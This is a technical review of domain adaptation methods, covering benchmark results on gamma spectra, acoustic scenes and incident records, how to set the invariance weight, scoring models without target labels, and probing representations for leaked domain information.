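Published comparisons mostly use photographs and digits, but three studies from 2026 test these choices on other kinds of data. The largest is *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, by Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026). A gamma spectrum records how much radiation a detector receives at each energy, and the task is to name the radioactive isotope. Labelled measurements are expensive, so they trained on about 1.4 million simulated spectra and adapted to unlabelled measurements from two handheld detectors, with 15,091 and 10,440 spectra of 32 isotopes. In a third test, the two domains were simulated with different software, and the task was to estimate the proportions in mixtures of up to 14 isotopes.

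They ran every combination of seven methods and five networks ten times. Averaged over the networks, the scores for the methods discussed above were as follows. The first two columns give percent accuracy, and the last gives agreement with the true proportions, where 100 is perfect:

| Method | Lanthanum bromide detector | Sodium iodide detector | Simulated mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 76.4 | 64.2 |
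| ADDA | 83.2 | 82.1 | 65.0 |
| CORAL | 86.3 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| MMD | 88.4 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| DANN | 91.4 | 89.7 | 67.1 |
| Trained on labelled target | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.0 |

On real detectors, DANN and MMD gained between 11 and 15 points. On sodium iodide they differed by one point, while individual networks typically varied by two or three points between runs. Using MMD instead of an adversary therefore lost little performance here. The best method also depended on the network. CORAL was best for the convolutional network on both detectors, at 93.7% and 89.5%, but not for any other network. On the simulated mixtures, no method improved the convolutional network.

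MMD adaptation changed which peak a transformer used to identify potassium-40. When trained only on simulations, the model relied on a 32 keV X-ray peak produced by the lanthanum bromide detector itself, and it recognized 17% of potassium-40 samples. After adaptation, it used the isotope's real line at 1460 keV and recognized 83%.

Lalor and colleagues also plotted the features in two dimensions. On the simulated mixtures, DANN visibly merged the domains in one transformer, but the score rose only from 65.3 to 69.1. On the measured spectra, the plots barely changed, but accuracy rose by 14 points or more. Overlap in such plots is therefore a poor guide to whether adaptation has worked.

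The reported gains may be overstated. The researchers tuned each method over 100 trials and kept target labels in the validation set. If the tuning used those labels, a practitioner without them should expect smaller gains. The measured data were also easy, since a model with target labels made no errors.

### Acoustic scenes: where conditioning failed

Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026), in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, compared DANN directly with CDAN. The task is to recognize ten settings, such as a park or a metro station, from sound. The source was 10,215 labelled clips from one recording device. Each of five other devices, three of them simulated, served in turn as the target, with 750 unlabelled clips for adaptation and 330 for testing. Average accuracies over the five devices, in percent, were:

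| Network | Ordinary training | DANN | CDAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaSST, a pretrained transformer | 63.9 | 72.0 | Did not converge |
| DcaseNet, a pretrained convolutional network | 56.7 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Small convolutional network, trained from scratch | 24.5 | 31.5 | 38.2 |

With 330 test clips per device, a single accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so DANN and CDAN are indistinguishable on DcaseNet. CDAN did better overall on the small network, where DANN fell below ordinary training on two simulated devices. CDAN training collapsed on the transformer.

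Dileep and colleagues attribute the collapse to CDAN's heavy dependence on the classifier's own predictions. That dependence is a real risk, but wrong predictions can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer started with the most accurate predictions of the three networks and CDAN helped a network that was right about a quarter of the time. Dileep and colleagues suggest that transformer features are less stable during training and leave this for later work. Until someone tests it, CDAN's failure on one transformer is a reason to try DANN as well, but it doesn't show that CDAN fails on transformers in general.

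### Incident records: recall without precision

The third study, *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), shows how a favourable headline figure can mislead. It combines 6,968 incidents from four American mass-shooting databases. Its models classify the severity of recorded incidents from details such as the location and the attacker's age, and do not predict future attacks. Each database in turn served as the target. The hardest target was the Gun Violence Archive, which has 6,162 incidents but records none of the five details about place and participants that the other databases provide.

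The measure was recall for the most severe class, the share of those incidents that a model finds. These are the results on the archive, averaged over the settings tested:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-boosted trees, no adaptation | 0 | 0 |
| The same trees with CORAL | 0 | 0 |
| The same trees with importance weighting | 0 | 0 |
| DANN | 0.28 | 0.0019 |

DANN was the only adaptation method that found any of the severe incidents, but its best setting reached a recall of only 0.47. Its precision, the share of flagged incidents that are severe, shows that when recall was high, DANN was flagging a large majority of the archive.

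The archive has only 2 or 11 severe incidents, depending on the definition. Flagging every incident would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0003 or 0.0018, and DANN's average precision is hardly better than that precision. DANN's recall on the Mother Jones database also fell by 0.22, though that change could be due to chance.

The comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect either, because DANN used a small neural network and the other methods used trees, a confound that Sharma and Sharma acknowledge. With adjusted decision thresholds, unadapted trees also reached an average recall of 0.20 in their best setting. The spread around that average is the same as if one run in five had found every severe incident and the other four had found none.

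The archive lacks five details that carry the signal. When the researchers masked these details in the other three databases too, the unadapted trees' recall there fell to zero. The absence of these details also identifies the archive perfectly, so an encoder that hides which database an example came from has to ignore them, and no choice of adversary can restore information the target lacks.

### Which method to try

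| Situation | Choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlabelled target films, similar prevalence, little time for tuning | MMD with several kernel widths, then DANN | MMD has one loss and no second network. Both gave consistent gains on measured gamma spectra. |
| The source model must not change, or the target uses a very different sensor | ADDA | The target gets its own encoder. A few labelled target films are needed to rule out swapped classes. |
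| Many classes, and a labelled sample shows that most target predictions are right | CDAN, with DANN as a check | Conditioning exposes mismatches within classes, but confident errors mislead it. |
| Prevalence differs between the domains | Class-weighted DANN or CDAN, or maximum classifier discrepancy | Unweighted matching forces errors. The discrepancy method doesn't require equal proportions. |
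| The domain loss falls to zero and stays there | Wasserstein critic, or MMD with wide kernels | Both can supply a gradient when the domains are far apart. |
| Several labelled sources, no target, enough cases of every class | One domain classifier per class | True labels prevent swapped classes among the sources, and prevalence drops out. |
| Several labelled sources, no target, few cases of some classes | A single many-way domain classifier, or CORAL | Neither has to learn from a handful of cases, but both are sensitive to prevalence. |
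| Several labelled sources whose populations differ for good reason | Invariant risk minimization | It allows the features to differ as long as they imply the same label. |
| The target lacks the inputs that carry the signal | None of these; collect the missing inputs | Alignment can only discard information. |

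## Setting the strength of invariance

Most alignment methods have an invariance weight λ, and a badly chosen weight can make even a suitable method perform worse than ordinary training. Without target labels, a practitioner can't choose the weight by measuring accuracy on the target. It helps to know first how much the choice affects accuracy.

### A sweep on PACS

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the weight in experiments on PACS, which has seven categories in four visual styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. They then measured how well a probe could identify an image's source style from its features within each class, where chance accuracy is 33.3%.

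| Invariance weight | Mismatch between domains within a class | Probe accuracy on the domain (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

The best weight raised target accuracy by 2.5 points but barely hid the domain, which the probe still identified correctly 89.5% of the time. At a weight of 1, target accuracy was 5 points lower than with no alignment. At a weight of 10, the domain was almost completely hidden, and target accuracy was close to chance for seven categories.

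The mismatch measured by the penalty was a poor guide to how well the domain was hidden. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.001 halved the mismatch but lowered probe accuracy by only one point. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 reduced the mismatch by a sixth but lowered probe accuracy by 14 points.

This sweep covers only one diagnostic split, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say which style they held out. The means at 0, 0.001 and 0.1 agree to two decimal places, which is odd for separately trained networks. The penalty is class-conditional optimal transport, not an adversary. It measures the smallest average squared distance that a class's features must move to match those of the same class in another domain, with a smoothing term that speeds up the computation. Its size depends on the scale of the features, so a weight of 0.01 here is no guide to the right weight for a gradient reversal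 layer. Accuracy may rise and fall in the same way under adversarial training, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of label information along with domain information. However, class-conditional invariance doesn't require discarding label information, since an encoder that outputs only the correct category satisfies it. Training more likely found an easier solution. Mapping every image to the same features brings the penalty to zero and gives a label loss of about $\ln 7\approx1.95$ per image. If the weighted penalty on informative features is larger than that, discarding label information lowers the total loss, unless the optimizer can find features that are both informative and aligned.

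A similar comparison gives a rough scale for λ in DANN. Features that hide the domain completely raise the sum of the two average domain losses from near 0 to $2\ln2\approx1.39$. If they also hide a balanced yes-or-no diagnosis, the diagnosis loss rises by $\ln2\approx0.69$. When λ is above 0.5, constant features score better on DANN's objective than features that fully reveal both diagnosis and hospital. Features that reveal only the diagnosis score better still, where they exist. The standard schedule ends at λ = 1, so training relies on the encoder finding such features.

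### When different features work in different domains

Nguyen and colleagues give a second reason for caution, using an example with four domains. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In domains 1 and 2, a feature $x_1$ always equals the label and $x_2$ is noise. In domains 3 and 4, $x_2$ always equals the label and $x_1$ is noise. They argue that a representation with the same distribution within each class in all four domains must suppress at least one feature. If it kept $x_1$, its distribution within each class would differ across domains, because $x_1$ is constant within a class in domains 1 and 2 but varies in domains 3 and 4.

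This argument holds for an encoder that keeps or drops each feature separately, but not for every encoder. Suppose the noise is a fair coin flip between 1 and −1:

| Domains | $(x_1,x_2)$ when $y=1$ | $(x_1,x_2)$ when $y=-1$ | Sum $x_1+x_2$ when $y=1$ | Sum when $y=-1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) or (1, −1) | (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 2 or 0 | 0 or −2 |
| 3 and 4 | (1, 1) or (−1, 1) | (1, −1) or (−1, −1) | 2 or 0 | 0 or −2 |

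The sum is perfectly invariant within each class, and it uses both features. A predictor that uses the sum, and guesses when the sum is 0, is right 75% of the time in every domain. No predictor can average more than 75% over the four domains unless it is given the domain, because (1, −1) has one label in domains 1 and 2 and the opposite label in domains 3 and 4.

When the two features disagree, full invariance has to discard the information about which is which. A predictor that knew the domain could use that information to be right every time. In this example, invariance therefore loses the 25 points of accuracy between a single rule for all domains and a separate rule for each pair.

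Their method is designed to recover such losses by aligning only some domains with each other. It uses six small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. Within each expert, the method aligns two domains on a class to the extent that the router sends images of that class from both domains to that expert. On PACS, the same architecture averaged 89.1% with no alignment, 87.1% with all domains aligned and 90.9% with the full method. The router receives only the image, so it can help in the four-domain example only if something else in the image reveals the domain. Training took about 12 times as long as ordinary training of a standard convolutional network.

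The right strength may also depend on the number of source domains. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CORAL on rotated and coloured digits, keeping the total number of training images fixed. Raising the weight from 1 to 500 lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 64.9% with nine source domains and from 69.4% to 59.8% with 17, a larger drop. However, each domain had fewer images when there were 17, which makes its covariance harder to estimate. They also did not test a weight of zero, so the results don't show whether CORAL helped at all.

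### The attainable frontier

When label rates differ between domains, full invariance makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable, as the label-shift lower bound established. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) studies what is attainable between full invariance and none. It describes each representation $z$ by two numbers. The mutual information between features and label, $I(y;z)$, measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, and $I(d;z)$ measures the same for the domain $d$. An ideal representation would have all the label information and no domain information.

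They assume that a film fully determines both the diagnosis and the hospital, so that any loss comes from the encoder. With $H$ for entropy and $p_S$ and $p_T$ for the two prevalences, they prove two results:

$$\max_{I(d;z)=0} I(y;z)=H(y)-|p_S-p_T|\,H(d),\qquad \min_{I(y;z)=H(y)} I(d;z)=I(d;y)$$

The left side is the most label information that a fully invariant representation can hold, and the right side is the least domain information that a representation can hold if it keeps all the information about the diagnosis.

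In the earlier case of 50% and 80% prevalence, with two hospitals of equal size, the diagnosis has an entropy of 0.934 bits and shares 0.073 bits with the hospital. A fully invariant representation can keep at most $0.934-0.3=0.634$ bits about the diagnosis. One encoder that reaches this limit marks 50% of patients at each hospital "sick" and 20% "healthy", always correctly, and the other 30% "unclear". The unclear patients are all healthy at the first hospital and all sick at the second. Each mark is equally common at both hospitals, so the mark carries no information about the hospital.

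An encoder can also mark only half of these patients "unclear" and give the true diagnosis for the rest:

| Encoder | Label information (bits) | Domain information (bits) | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives every diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.073 | 0% |
| Marks 15% of patients unclear | 0.784 | 0.022 | 7.5% |
| Marks 30% of patients unclear | 0.634 | 0 | 15% |

Losing the first 0.15 bits of information about the diagnosis removes 0.051 bits of information about the domain, and losing the next 0.15 bits removes only 0.022, so the last of the domain information takes the largest loss of diagnostic information per bit to remove.

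This affects how the representation responds to λ. Suppose training maximizes $I(y;z)-\lambda I(d;z)$ over encoders that differ only in how many of these patients they mark "unclear". When λ is below about 2.5, the best encoder gives every diagnosis. When λ is about 3.8, it marks half of the 30% "unclear", and it reaches full invariance only as λ grows without limit. These thresholds are specific to this example, but they illustrate how a moderate λ can remove machine marks and other harmless differences without affecting the diagnosis.

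Zhao and colleagues also show that any mixture of two attainable points is attainable, because an encoder can choose at random, for each film, which of two representations to output. An equal mixture of the first and last encoders in the table has 0.784 bits of label information and 0.037 bits of domain information. The middle encoder does better, with the same label information and only 0.022 bits of domain information, so the true frontier can lie beyond the straight line between the two extremes.

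That line gives a test for a poor trade-off. A representation is suboptimal if

$$\frac{I(d;z)}{I(d;y)}+\frac{H(y\mid z)}{|p_S-p_T|\,H(d)}>1$$

where $H(y\mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the diagnosis. In the example, a model that leaks 0.05 bits about the hospital and leaves 0.2 bits of the diagnosis uncertain scores $0.68+0.67=1.35$, so some other encoder would be better on one count and no worse on the other. The test needs labels from both domains, so it suits a comparison of labelled sources. Information is also hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, and the guarantee that Zhao and colleagues give for finite samples covers features with a limited number of discrete values.

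The loss from the last step to full invariance is even clearer when the label is a continuous quantity, such as bone age. Suppose bone age has a correlation of 0.5 with a continuous property of the domain, such as a machine's exposure setting. Fully invariant features can then explain at most 75% of the variance in bone age. If the features are allowed to explain up to 5% of the variance in exposure, the limit rises to 91%. Zhao and colleagues prove that such limits are exact when the underlying features follow a Gaussian distribution.

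All these drawbacks come from making the overall distribution of features the same across domains. They disappear if the distributions only have to match within each class, so when the sources are labelled, a class-conditional penalty handles unequal class prevalence better than a small λ does.

### Using the domain instead of hiding it

In the four-domain example, no single rule could be right more than 75% of the time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, respond to this kind of problem by training a classifier for each source domain and using signs of the domain to decide which classifiers to trust. Their method, LADDER, works as follows:

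1. Train two encoders, one for content and one for style. The content encoder predicts the label, with a gradient reversal layer to discourage domain information. The style encoder learns to identify the domain.
2. Freeze both encoders and fit a separate label predictor on the content features of each source domain.
3. Store the distribution of style features for each source.
4. Collect unlabelled films from the target and measure the distance $d_e$ between their style distribution and that of each source $e$.
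5. Keep the $K$ nearest sources and average their predictors' outputs, before conversion to probabilities, with weights $w_e\propto e^{-d_e/\tau}$.

If the three sources are at distances 1, 2 and 4 and $\tau=1$, their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal.

LADDER still removes domain information from the content features, but this does no harm in the four-domain example. All four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common in every domain, so a domain classifier that isn't given the label can't use them to tell the domains apart, and the encoder can keep both. Each source predictor then learns the right rule for its own domain. The method assumes that domains with similar style have similar rules. If a hospital's images looked like those from domain 1 but followed the rule of domain 3, LADDER would rely on the wrong predictor.

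Jiang and colleagues tested it on satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, with years as source domains (FMoW), and on camera-trap pictures of 182 wildlife classes, with camera locations as domains (iWildCam). Averages over five runs, in percent, were:

| Method | FMoW accuracy | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 46.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML, which gives the network an average of target features | 47.9 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
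| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER with the nearest source only | 49.1 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On satellite images, LADDER gained 3.5 points over ordinary training. Equal weights gave 3.0 of those points, so most of the benefit came from the encoders and separate predictors, not from matching styles. On camera-trap images, matching styles added 17 points over equal weights. But on macro F1, which counts every species equally, however rare, LADDER was hardly better than ordinary training and worse than ARM-CML, so its gains were mainly on common species.

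The method needs a set of unlabelled target images before it can predict, and on iWildCam it also needs a record of which camera took each one. A hospital with its own archive could meet these conditions, but a manufacturer could not if its model must diagnose the first film at a new hospital.

### Scoring a model without target labels

A practitioner who aligns the domains has to choose λ using a substitute for target accuracy. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes only a few fair options, including accuracy on the source, prior beliefs about how common each label is, and the method's own objective on held-out target data.

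Reverse validation turns the adaptation around, so that true labels are available at the end. To test one value of λ for a move from NIH to Mount Sinai:

1. Adapt a model with labelled NIH films and unlabelled Mount Sinai films.
2. Use it to diagnose the Mount Sinai films, and treat these diagnoses as labels.
3. Train a second model in the opposite direction with the same λ. Mount Sinai, with its predicted labels, is now the source, and NIH, without labels, is the target.
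4. Measure the second model's accuracy against the true NIH labels.
5. Repeat for the other values of λ and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

If the first model's diagnoses were mostly noise, the second will usually do badly at NIH. The procedure doubles the training time. It also normally scores a whole training run, so it doesn't show when to stop training.

Entropy scores only need the model's predictions on target films. With $p_i$ for the predicted probabilities on film $i$, the simplest is the average entropy $\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)$, and lower is better because confident predictions are often right. But a model that calls every patient sick with complete certainty gets a perfect score. The information-maximization score tries to correct this by also rewarding variety:

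$$\text{IM}=H\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)$$

The model that calls everyone sick now scores 0, while a model that confidently calls half the patients sick and the other half healthy scores 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. This scoring suits a problem with balanced classes, but at NIH only 1.2% of films carry a pneumonia label, so a perfect model would score only 0.09 bits, far below the model that splits patients in half.

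Importance-weighted scores apply importance weighting to the errors on labelled source films. Suppose 80% of source films come from wards and 20% from an emergency department, and the target has the opposite mix. A model that is wrong on 5% of ward films and 20% of emergency films has a source error of 8%. Weights of 0.25 and 4 correct the mix and give

$$0.8\times0.25\times0.05+0.2\times4\times0.20=0.17$$

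This 17% is the true target error if the error rate for each kind of film is the same at both hospitals.

In practice a domain classifier supplies the weights. If it gives a source film a probability $q$ of coming from the target, and the two hospitals supplied equally many films, the weight is $w=q/(1-q)$. Deep embedded validation (DEV) adds a correction to reduce noise. With $L$ for the weighted losses and bars for averages,

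$$\text{DEV}=\bar L-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}\,(\bar w-1)$$

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, print this correction with a plus sign, which would add noise instead of removing it. They also warn that the score can become extremely large when the weights hardly vary.

Importance weighting is a poor way to choose λ if the domain classifier works on the learned features. A strong λ makes the hospitals indistinguishable in those features, which brings every weight close to 1. The score then reduces to ordinary source error, even if the alignment has ruined the diagnosis at the target hospital.

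A model that has swapped the classes can also get the best possible value on all these scores. The predictor in the earlier one-dimensional example is wrong on every target input, yet its predictions are confident and balanced, and its weighted source error is zero. If the second model in reverse validation learns the same alignment, it swaps the labels back and classifies every source input correctly. Reverse validation gives the first model a poor score only if the second training run happens to find a different alignment.

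### How reliable the scores are

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared such scores with true target accuracy at 1.36 million points during training. They tested information maximization, DEV and soft neighbourhood density, which is higher when target features have many close neighbours. None correlated well with accuracy, and soft neighbourhood density seemed to rank models in reverse order. They concluded that choosing models by such scores lowers accuracy far more than choosing one adaptation algorithm over another does.

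In their larger 2022 study, Musgrave and colleagues saved a million versions of models from ten algorithms on 31 transfer tasks, with 100 random settings for each algorithm and task. They then ranked 35 variants of the scores by how well each one ordered the models, giving more weight to models near the top.

Source accuracy was the best score on average for six of the ten algorithms, and also the best on Office-31 and Office-Home. It did poorly on the digit task and DomainNet, where the best score was one that rewards confident and varied predictions, much like information maximization. Soft neighbourhood density did worst throughout. The three best pairings of algorithm and score all used a score that measures how well the predicted classes match clusters in the target features.

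No score was therefore best in every case, and finding out which one suits a new task would require target labels. Musgrave and colleagues proposed the clustering and confidence measures themselves, so independent confirmation would be useful. They left out reverse validation because it doesn't score individual versions of a model, so their ranking is no evidence for or against it.

### What happens when researchers use target labels

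In most published work, researchers avoid this problem by using target labels to choose settings. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. The code for 33 of these used target labels for selection, in full or in part. Six of the papers described using reverse validation or an importance-weighted score, but the code for five used target labels and the code for the sixth used target entropy.

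In the PACS sweep, the best weight gives a gain of 2.5 points, but finding it requires the target accuracies. Picking at random among 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would gain 0.8 points on average, and picking 1 would lose 5.1. Nguyen and colleagues state that they used no target data for tuning, but their final runs on every dataset used 0.01, the weight that did best on the target in the sweep. If the sweep influenced that choice, their PACS result is somewhat optimistic.

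Choosing λ by accuracy on target labels can produce an apparent gain even when λ has no effect. Suppose every setting has the same true accuracy, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point. The best of six settings will then exceed the true accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and the best of 100 by 2.5 points. A new method tuned over 100 settings will therefore seem to beat an equally accurate baseline that was run once.

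Equal tuning removes much of this advantage. Musgrave and colleagues tried 100 settings of every algorithm on each task and chose among them using target labels. Average accuracy on Office-31 was 81.3% for ordinary training, 86.7% for DANN and 88.7% for the best combination of methods. CDAN reached 85.3%, below DANN, and ADDA 76.2%, below ordinary training. Papers from 2021 had reported an average lead over DANN of up to 15.7 points on a single Office-31 task, but the largest lead in this comparison was 5.6 points. Part of the difference may arise because Musgrave and colleagues tested on target images kept out of training, which most papers don't do.

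### Choosing a weight in practice

With three or more labelled sources, the fairest way to choose λ is to hold out each source in turn, train on the others with several values of λ, and pick the value with the best average performance on the held-out sources. This method uses real labels, none of them from the target. The best value may differ slightly when the model is trained on all the sources.

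With one source and an unlabelled target, a practitioner can try λ = 0 and then weights spaced by factors of ten, with several runs at each value. A clear fall in source accuracy indicates a collapse and rules out that weight. Reverse validation or information maximization can be used to compare the remaining weights, and the smaller weight is the safer choice if the scores disagree. In the PACS sweep, a weight ten times too small did no worse than no alignment, while one a hundred times too large did 5 points worse.

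A labelled target sample is more useful than any of these scores. Musgrave and colleagues argue that such labels should go into training, since some labelled data is better than none. But holding some back helps catch swapped classes. If the sample is large enough, one half can be used to choose λ and the other only to report the final accuracy.

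## Testing whether the domain is hidden

A labelled target sample measures the finished model's accuracy, but not whether the hospital can still be identified from the representation. Even if the domain classifier from training is right only 50% of the time, another classifier might still identify the hospital, because the encoder was trained specifically to defeat the first one.

Suppose the representation has two features and the domain classifier currently relies on the first. The encoder can reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50% by moving the information that identifies the hospital from the first feature to the second. A new classifier that uses both features would then identify the hospital for every film. The old classifier would eventually learn to use the second feature too, but the encoder could move the information again, and training may stop at any point in this cycle.

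### What a second classifier found

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained networks to classify tweets, using a gradient reversal layer to try to hide the author's race, gender or age. The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels came from a model that used location and wording, and the gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 users. They balanced the tweets for both the main label and the attribute to be hidden, so a random guess was right 50% of the time.

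They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe on the same tweets, with the same architecture as the adversary. After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary was right about race 49.0% of the time, but the probe reached 56.0%. The pattern was similar in the other experiments:

| Main task and hidden attribute | Probe after ordinary training (%) | Adversary's distance from 50% (points) | Probe after adversarial training (%) |
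| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 3.9 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 0.5 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 0.4 | 57.3 |

On the sentiment task, the adversary removed more than half of the probe's advantage over chance. For gender and age, it removed less than a quarter, although the adversary's own accuracy was almost exactly 50%.

Probes trained on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested on the other 10% still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder's overfitting to those tweets does not fully explain the gap. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words are part of the cause, because the encoder gets few chances to adjust its features for them. A machine that took only a few of a hospital's films might be hard to hide for the same reason.

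They also tried to strengthen the adversary. These are the probe's accuracies, in percent, with the best setting of each kind:

| Training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard adversary | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| One wider adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| One adversary with a different λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five adversaries at once | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

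Only the set of five adversaries, which started from different random weights, reduced the leak for all three attributes. With ten, the network could not learn the main task. The leak for age was lowest at λ = 5, but accuracy on the main task fell to 69.0%, from 74.7% without an adversary. The same λ made the sentiment network useless. Restarting the adversary at intervals, starting its training early and adding layers to it did not help further. The middle two rows probably overstate how well their remedies work, because they show the best of several noisy results.

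Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) later weakened part of this evidence in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, which repeated the mention-detection experiments with Elazar as a co-author. The probe did poorly on new tweets, both from the same source and from other sources, and so did a probe on the ordinarily trained network. They conclude that the probe had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. One possible explanation is that it learned the habits of individual users, since the gender and age labels came from only 436 people. The sentiment result is more reliable, because the probe there reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

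The same gap has since appeared in face recognition. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) trains models to remove gender from the features that face recognition systems store for each person. In one variant of the method, the classifier used in training scored at most 51.8% at predicting gender, but a fresh network scored at least 62.2% on the same models. Noise may account for part of the gap, since the training classifier received randomly perturbed features and the fresh network received clean ones. The paper's main method, which also trains against a classifier, passed the stricter test, with the best of four kinds of fresh probe scoring at most 52.5%. It also matched faces more accurately than any of ten earlier methods under the same limit.

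### The probing procedure

A probe's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. If a probe has an average cross-entropy loss of $L_{\text{probe}}$ on new films, the representation must hold at least this much information about the domain:

$$I(d;z)\ \ge\ H(d)-L_{\text{probe}}$$

For two equally common hospitals, $H(d)$ is 0.693 nats, so a loss of 0.60 proves that at least 0.093 nats remain. A loss of 0.693 proves nothing, because a better probe might do better. The procedure therefore has to give the probes every reasonable chance:

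1. Freeze the encoder and encode films that it never trained on. Divide them by patient into training, validation and test sets, so that a probe can't succeed by recognizing a patient.
2. Balance the domains within each class. Use equal numbers of sick patients' films from the two hospitals, and equal numbers of healthy patients' films.
3. Rescale every feature to the same average and spread. Öztürk and colleagues found that when the features were bunched together, a deep probe with neither rescaling nor class weights assigned every image to the same gender. Its failure could easily pass for successful removal.
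4. Train probes of rising capacity: logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer, then a deeper one. Add a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can detect small local clusters. Choose settings on the validation films and report the most successful probe.
5. Compare the result with chance. With 1,000 test films, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the best of several probes will tend to be too high. Repeating the procedure with shuffled domain labels shows how high it gets by luck. An accuracy well below 50% is also a leak, because reversing the answers puts it above 50%.
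6. Run the same probes on an ordinarily trained encoder. A score of 60% is a large improvement if that encoder gives 99%, but not if it gives 61%. If the method also reduces the number of features, compare it with a plain reduction that ignores the domain. On faces, such reductions beat almost every setting of four published removal methods over a wide range of leakage.
7. Train separate probes within each class and report every class separately.

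### Why to test within each class

Balancing matters because the diagnosis alone helps predict the hospital when prevalence differs. If 50% of patients are sick at the source and 80% at the target, a probe can assign every sick patient to the target and every healthy one to the source. With 1,000 films from each hospital, it would be right on 500 source films and 800 target films, or 65% of the total, without using any information about the machines.

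Testing each class separately does not solve this problem unless each class has equal numbers of films from the two domains. Of the 1,300 sick patients' films, 62% come from the target hospital, and of the 700 healthy patients' films, 71% come from the source hospital. A probe that ignores the features and always names the more common hospital in each class would therefore score 62% and 71%. With 500 sick and 200 healthy patients' films from each hospital, it would score 50% in both classes. Another solution is to report AUC, which is 0.5 for a constant answer regardless of the balance between domains.

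Testing all classes together can also miss a leak. In the two-machine example, sick patients go to machine A at the source hospital and machine B at the target. If the representation keeps only the machine's mark, a probe on all films scores 50%, even though the mark always identifies the hospital among sick patients.

The within-class test can therefore detect swapped classes, but only with true target diagnoses. Predicted diagnoses would not work, because a predictor trained at the source labels every film from machine A "sick". The mark never varies among films with that prediction, so the probe would again score 50%. In unsupervised adaptation, this test therefore also needs a small labelled target sample.

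### Removing the domain without an adversary

An alternative to the adversary is to remove the domain by direct calculation from a finished representation. Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the attribute and deletes the direction it uses:

$$z\ \leftarrow\ z-\frac{w^\top z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

It then trains another classifier on the result and repeats the step, because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection based on group averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of this method, and disturbed the rest of the representation less.

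*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the domains have the same average features. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a hospital's films is at least the loss at their average score. If both hospitals have the same average features, a linear classifier gives them the same average score, and assigning that score to every film does at least as well.

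The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the features, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $\delta$ the difference between the two domain averages. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula for two domains is

$$r(z)=z-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

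The fraction measures how far a film lies along the difference between the domains, allowing for correlations among features. LEACE uses no second network and no λ. It also deletes far fewer dimensions than repeated projection. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable.

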